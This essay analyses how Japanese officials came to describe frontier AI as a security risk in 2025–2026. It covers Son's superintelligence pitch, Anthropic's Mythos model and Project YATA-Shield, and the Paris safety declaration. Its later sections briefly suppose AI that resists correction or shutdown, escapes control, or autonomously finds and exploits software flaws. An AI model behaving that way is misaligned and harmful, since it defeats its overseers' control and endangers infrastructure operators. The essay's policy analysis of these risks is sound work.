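SoftBank's largest dealings with the Japanese state may be over electricity. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, with backing from state-owned lenders and insurers. One of the first projects the two governments chose, in February 2026, was a gas-fired power station in Ohio worth about $33 billion. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is to run it. The project is worth far more than all the computing subsidies, but it was chosen for reasons of trade policy.

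In June 2026 Son said that SoftBank was considering an investment in Tokyo Electric Power, Japan's largest utility (Seo, 2026, *Son Masayoshi says there is no time to retire*). The Japanese state has held a majority of the utility's voting shares since 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear accident. SoftBank would therefore have to negotiate with the government, which would give Son a reason to explain why he expects AI to need so much power. Officials could agree that data centres need electricity without accepting his explanation.

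### Washington

Son had delivered the same message to President Trump two weeks before he met Ishiba. A photograph in News4JAX's *SoftBank and OpenAI set up joint company to push artificial intelligence services* (2025) shows him with Trump, Altman and Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, at the White House on 21 January 2025. They were announcing Stargate, a plan to build AI data centres in the United States. The size of the investment was unclear, since AFP reported "up to" $500 billion and Kyodo "at least" $500 billion.

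Son told the audience that AGI was coming very soon, and that superintelligence would follow and solve problems people had never thought they could solve. Trump talked about jobs, electricity and keeping the technology in the United States instead of China. Two days later he signed an executive order on AI that called for American dominance in the interest of prosperity and national security. The order did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

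Trump adopted "super intelligence" in September 2026, but he applied it to all AI, not in Son's sense. By then the term was common in the American AI industry. Meta had named a laboratory after it in 2025, and Altman had used it for years. Trump may have taken the term from Son, whom he had heard use it at the White House 20 months earlier, but he had also met many other people who used it.

Trump's version has spread through diplomacy faster than Son's. On 4 October 2026, seven European countries endorsed the American declaration that drops the term AI, according to Constantin. Four days later, Takaichi refused to do the same, 经济日报 reported, citing Kyodo. The Japanese government rejected the word even in its weakest sense, although its most powerful ally was promoting it.

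### Seoul

Son received a fuller public hearing in South Korea. On 5 December 2025 he met President Lee Jae-myung in Seoul to discuss AI, chips and infrastructure investment, according to Jiji Press's *SoftBank Group Chief Son Meets with S. Korean Pres. Lee* (2025). Lee hoped Son would act as a bridge between South Korea and Japan.

Lee's office let reporters hear part of the conversation. Son told the president that ASI was the next step and would be 10,000 times as capable as people, and he repeated his comparison with goldfish. Lee asked whether such a machine might win the Nobel Prize in Literature, and Son thought it would. The Japanese government has published no similar account of the meeting with Ishiba, so it is only a reasonable guess that Ishiba heard the same forecast.

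Lee did not change his policy to match. He had aimed to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers since his election campaign that spring. In a budget speech a month before Son arrived, he had called for an "AI expressway", a national network of computing and data. The practical result of the visit was an agreement with Arm, SoftBank's chip designer, to train about 1,400 Korean chip engineers.

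Son is more likely to have influenced an earlier South Korean president, Moon Jae-in. In July 2019 he told Moon that South Korea should concentrate on AI, then on AI, and then again on AI. Moon's government published a national AI strategy that December. But the South Korean government had been investing heavily in AI since March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Son probably added some urgency to an existing policy. His 2019 advice was also much easier to adopt than his 2025 forecast, because a government can spend more on AI without deciding when machines will surpass people.

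## Frontier AI as a security risk in official language, 2026

In the spring of 2026, Japanese officials began to treat the most capable AI models as a danger to national security. In April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. The Japanese government adopted countermeasures on 19 May. By 9 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was naming both cyberattacks and loss of control as security challenges from advanced AI.

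### What Mythos could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. These are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, so no patch exists. Attackers and defenders can use the same list of flaws, and whoever gets it first has the advantage. Anthropic therefore let a small group of organisations use the model through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. The organisations paid $25 per million input tokens, roughly the text of several novels, so price alone would not have deterred many criminals.

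The head start was short. By 21 August, Anthropic had put a successor, Mythos 5, into its security product and planned to add it to partners' tools, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and says that a model able to understand and change complex software can also find the weak points in it. Unimon, a company blog that covered the Japanese response, instead calls Mythos "a cybersecurity-specialized AI". A government could treat a specialised product as one more hacking tool. But if hacking skill comes from general progress in AI, every leading developer's next model will probably have it, and officials need to follow AI as a whole.

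Some security experts thought the alarm in Japan's financial sector was excessive. Most attackers still rely on leaked passwords and tricking employees, according to ThaiCERT's *Japan’s Financial Sector on Alert Over Mythos, Fears Advanced Vulnerability Discovery Capabilities*. But the same experts expected other AI systems to catch up with Mythos, which is a good reason to fix old software early.

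### Project YATA-Shield

The financial authorities were the first to act publicly. On 12 May the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced a 36-member task force on the risks from Mythos, according to ThreatCluster's *Japan Launches Task Force Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats from Mythos Model*. The task force included the Bank of Japan, financial institutions, Anthropic and OpenAI. Unimon reported that the Financial Services Agency, which regulates the banks, also worked with the central bank and the major lenders on defences.

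A week later the government adopted a broader package, Project YATA-Shield, at its first interagency meeting on AI-related cyber risks. *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (Sakamaki, 2026) reported the decision on 19 May. YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI". It also refers to the Yata no Kagami, the sacred mirror in Japan's imperial regalia, because officials wanted to see the threat as accurately as a mirror reflects.

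The health ministry summarised the package in slides for its own sector. Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare of Japan's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* lists five measures for finding and fixing flaws:

- closer work with foreign governments and big technology companies
- warnings to software vendors
- technical support from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI)
- development of new technology
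- use of high-performance AI to strengthen cyber defence

Four more measures protect infrastructure operators and the government itself. Officials would issue warnings, begin the work in finance and extend it to other sectors, help train specialists, and check the government's own systems. Operators should patch the most dangerous flaws quickly, keep several layers of defence and prepare for a successful attack. Most of this is ordinary security advice that a careful operator would have followed without Mythos. The urgency and the defenders' use of advanced AI are new.

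The slides also name the models that prompted the package, identifying its causes more plainly than most official texts of this period. They describe Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos and OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.5-Cyber to some verified users, and they refer readers to British and American government warnings.

On 3 June the digital minister, Takuya Matsumoto, announced that the government had gained access to Mythos Preview and would use it in YATA-Shield, according to PulseAugur. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that some Japanese financial institutions also had access. PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense* reported that the national cyber office had been preparing the package since April, in contact with the American government and Anthropic. Japan therefore needed a foreign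 company's permission to use the model in its own defence.

AISI had few people for its part of this work. In December 2025, the LDP put AISI's staff at 30 and wanted 60, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. Doubling the staff, as promised in the first AI Basic Plan, would have left AISI with less than a third of the 200 people Takaichi wanted.

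### Official wording before and after Mythos

Japanese officials had discussed AI and security before April. On 19 December 2025 Takaichi told ministers that anxiety about AI safety was growing and that "AI will dictate our national power", according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. The Liberal Democratic Party issued an urgent proposal on AISI the same day. The party wanted developers worldwide to have AISI evaluate their frontier models before release, and wanted the institute to prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had spoken to the party seven weeks earlier.

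Takaichi gave security less space in her early 2026 messages to India's AI summit and the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, both published by the Government of Japan. In both, she mentioned information security as one example of the risks to minimise while promoting innovation. At the start of April, she and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to cooperate more closely on safety and security risks from AI models, according to the Government of Japan's summary of their joint statement.

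| Date | Occasion | How officials described the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | Takaichi's message to India's AI summit | Risks to minimise, including information security |
| 15 March 2026 | Takaichi's message to the Hiroshima Friends Group | The same |
| Early April 2026 | Joint statement with France | Safety and security risks from AI models |
| 19 May 2026 | Project YATA-Shield | AI's growing ability to find software flaws |
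| 10 July 2026 | Takaichi's speech on the second AI Basic Plan | Misuse of high-performance AI in cyberattacks |
| 9 November 2026 | Takaichi's remarks to the French-hosted meeting | Cyberattacks and loss of control |

After Mythos, officials wrote less about AI in general and more about the most capable models. In Japan's statement to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum, a parliamentary vice-minister listed the familiar concerns of disinformation, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity, then said that high-performance AI had made these risks more complex and more serious, according to the text published by the Government of Japan.

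Japan's second AI Basic Plan describes an attack in which agentic AI finds a flaw, plans how to exploit it, carries out the plan and corrects its mistakes, all on its own. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Japan Revises AI Basic Plan Six Months In*, the draft of 19 June named Mythos as the cause of the growing risk. The finished plan's opening chapter describes the risk without naming any model. If the newsletter is right, officials turned a reaction to one product into a general statement about AI, which will still be relevant after companies replace Mythos.

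The new emphasis did not appear everywhere. Takaichi could have said in February much of what she said at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, a month after the government adopted YATA-Shield. She called AI an engine of global growth and spoke of addressing risks appropriately, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026).

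### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Hackers attacked dozens of Japanese businesses in October, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*. Takaichi called ministers together on 26 October and promised an emergency package. In the remarks published by the Government of Japan, she treated AI mainly as a tool for defence and did not attribute the attacks to it. She wanted elite testers to use high-performance AI to simulate attacks on companies' systems, and she wanted ministries to use it to check their own systems sooner than planned.

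The package of 6 November combined basic precautions, better intelligence and investigation, a more active response to attackers, and help for victims. According to the Government of Japan, the cabinet took about ¥10 billion from its reserve fund to start the work. Takaichi asked operators of essential infrastructure to report attacks within hours, or at least the same day, because attacks happen so quickly in the age of AI. ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) mentions rescue teams for organisations under attack.

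Ministers had to respond to large data leaks whether or not AI had helped the hackers, so some of that autumn's security language would have appeared without Mythos or any other new model. The leaks also gave Takaichi a new domestic reason to talk about cyberattacks three days later.

### The Paris meeting of 9 November

Takaichi joined the French-hosted meeting online. She said cutting-edge AI was creating new security challenges, "such as its use in cyberattacks and loss of control", according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She argued that countries had to cooperate because the effects cross borders, and that they should both support innovation and deal with risks. She also repeated her wish to host an AI summit in Japan soon.

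Jiji paraphrased Takaichi's remarks, so the English wording doesn't show exactly how she described loss of control. She might have meant an AI that resists correction, or only a system that fails in ways its operators can't stop. Either would go further than the two AI Basic Plans, whose risk lists omit loss of control. Unlike the communications minister in September 2025, Takaichi raised the subject before foreign governments, not only cabinet colleagues.

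The declaration issued at the meeting uses the same term. It calls for common methods to evaluate frontier models, with attention to misuse and to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers promise ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Takaichi had presented the communications ministry's controllability principle to the G7 in 2016, and recalled that initiative in her March 2026 message to the Friends Group, published by the Government of Japan. Her awareness that people might lose control of AI therefore predates Mythos and did not depend on forecasts of superintelligence.

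Whether Japan signed the declaration is harder to establish, because the published lists disagree:

| Source | Published | Is Japan a signatory? | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian prime minister's website | 9 November | No | Six states, and the Japanese company Sakana AI |
| Dutch government website | 10 November | Yes | Nine states, including Britain and Sierra Leone, without Sakana AI |
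| Sumikai, a German site on Japan | 11 November | No | None |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) notes that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a slightly later text that includes "verification" among the urgent priorities. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also includes it, but the Canadian version does not. Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026), written for Sumikai, reported that Takaichi did not sign, which would have been correct on the evening of the meeting.

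Japan therefore probably joined a little late, between the publication of the two official lists. The Dutch list adds Japan but drops the only Japanese company, which could be a clerical mix-up. However, the same list also adds Britain and Sierra Leone, which makes a real update more likely.

None of these accounts gives Japan's reasons for signing or waiting. Japan had good reasons to join, since the declaration names the Hiroshima AI Process first among the efforts it builds on, and Macron supported Takaichi's plan for a summit. It also had a reason to hesitate. Signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but Japan's AI Promotion Act sets no such standards and has no penalties. The government could still keep the promise by recognising voluntary standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that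 the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

### Third place in AI

Japan will declare its aim to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China when it revises its three key national security documents at the end of the year, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). Officials showed the LDP an outline of the economic security sections on 25 November and won broad approval. The cabinet has yet to adopt the documents, so the wording could still change.

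Under the outline, Japan would rely less on other countries' AI, invest heavily in automated driving and physical AI, and develop technology that makes it indispensable to others. The July plan had already set most of these goals as part of "AI Sovereignty". The ranking is the new element, and it is ambitious for a country that was twelfth in private AI investment in 2023.

Japan last revised the three documents in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any government revising them in 2026 would have had to say much more about AI, even without Mythos.

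An official who expected superintelligence would be unlikely to set third place as a goal. Third place is worth having if AI resembles cars or machine tools, where several countries can prosper. In the winner-takes-all market that Masayoshi Son expects, the third-place country would depend on the winner almost as much as countries ranked far lower.

### AGI and superintelligence in the autumn statements

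Takaichi did not mention AGI or superintelligence in her remarks to the cybersecurity ministers on 26 October and 6 November or to the growth strategy council on 6 November, as published by the Government of Japan. The growth council discussed physical AI, chips and drug development. Jiji's reports on the Paris meeting and on the security documents use neither term.

When she refused on 8 October to rename AI "SI", she did not address the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. She did not address it in her remarks to the three ministerial meetings either. The accord uses "super intelligence" in the new American sense, so even an endorsement from Tokyo would not have shown that officials expected machines to surpass human ability.

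### Demonstrated ability or years of forecasts

The simplest explanation for the new language is that officials saw what Mythos could do and heard what allied governments were doing about it. The dates fit, and the YATA-Shield slides name both the models and the British and American warnings. Officials also wrote about something AI could already do, finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not predict when it would surpass people.

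The declaration in front of Takaichi and her ministry's work in 2016 explain the part of her statement about loss of control better than Mythos does. Anthropic withheld Mythos because people might misuse it, and a model can find thousands of flaws on request and still obey its operators.

Talk about AI safety clearly helped prepare Japanese officials to take the news about Mythos seriously, but it is much less clear that forecasts of superintelligence did. Japan acted fast, and both Takaichi and the LDP had asked for a stronger AISI four months before Mythos appeared. The party's December proposal concerned cyberattacks and model testing, with Britain's institute as its benchmark, and the people who had been warning about those subjects were mostly developers and safety researchers. A minister who had often heard that AI would overtake people might still have accepted a surprising report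 about Mythos more readily than one who thought of AI as a chatbot.

Both explanations can be true, since a demonstration can determine when a government responds while earlier debate affects how far the response goes. Ministries' internal papers from April and May would help distinguish them. Briefings based on test results and calls with Washington and London would support the simpler explanation, while briefings that presented Mythos as a step toward superintelligence would support the other. People can request such papers under Japan's information disclosure law, but the government may withhold those that affect national security.

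If governments that had heard little about superintelligence responded to Mythos as quickly as Japan did and in similar words, Japan's response needs no special explanation. A fair comparison would have to account for how much old software each country runs and whether Anthropic gave it access to Mythos.

A leap in some skill without an obvious use for attackers, such as pure mathematics, would be a better test of whether officials expect superintelligence or are only reacting to threats. It would give them little reason to change their language unless they saw it as a warning of superintelligence. AISI's choice of tests could be just as informative. If the government asks AISI to test only whether models can break into computers, it is treating frontier AI as a cybersecurity problem. Tests of whether a model can improve itself or resist being shut down would show that officials are preparing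 for risks beyond cybersecurity.
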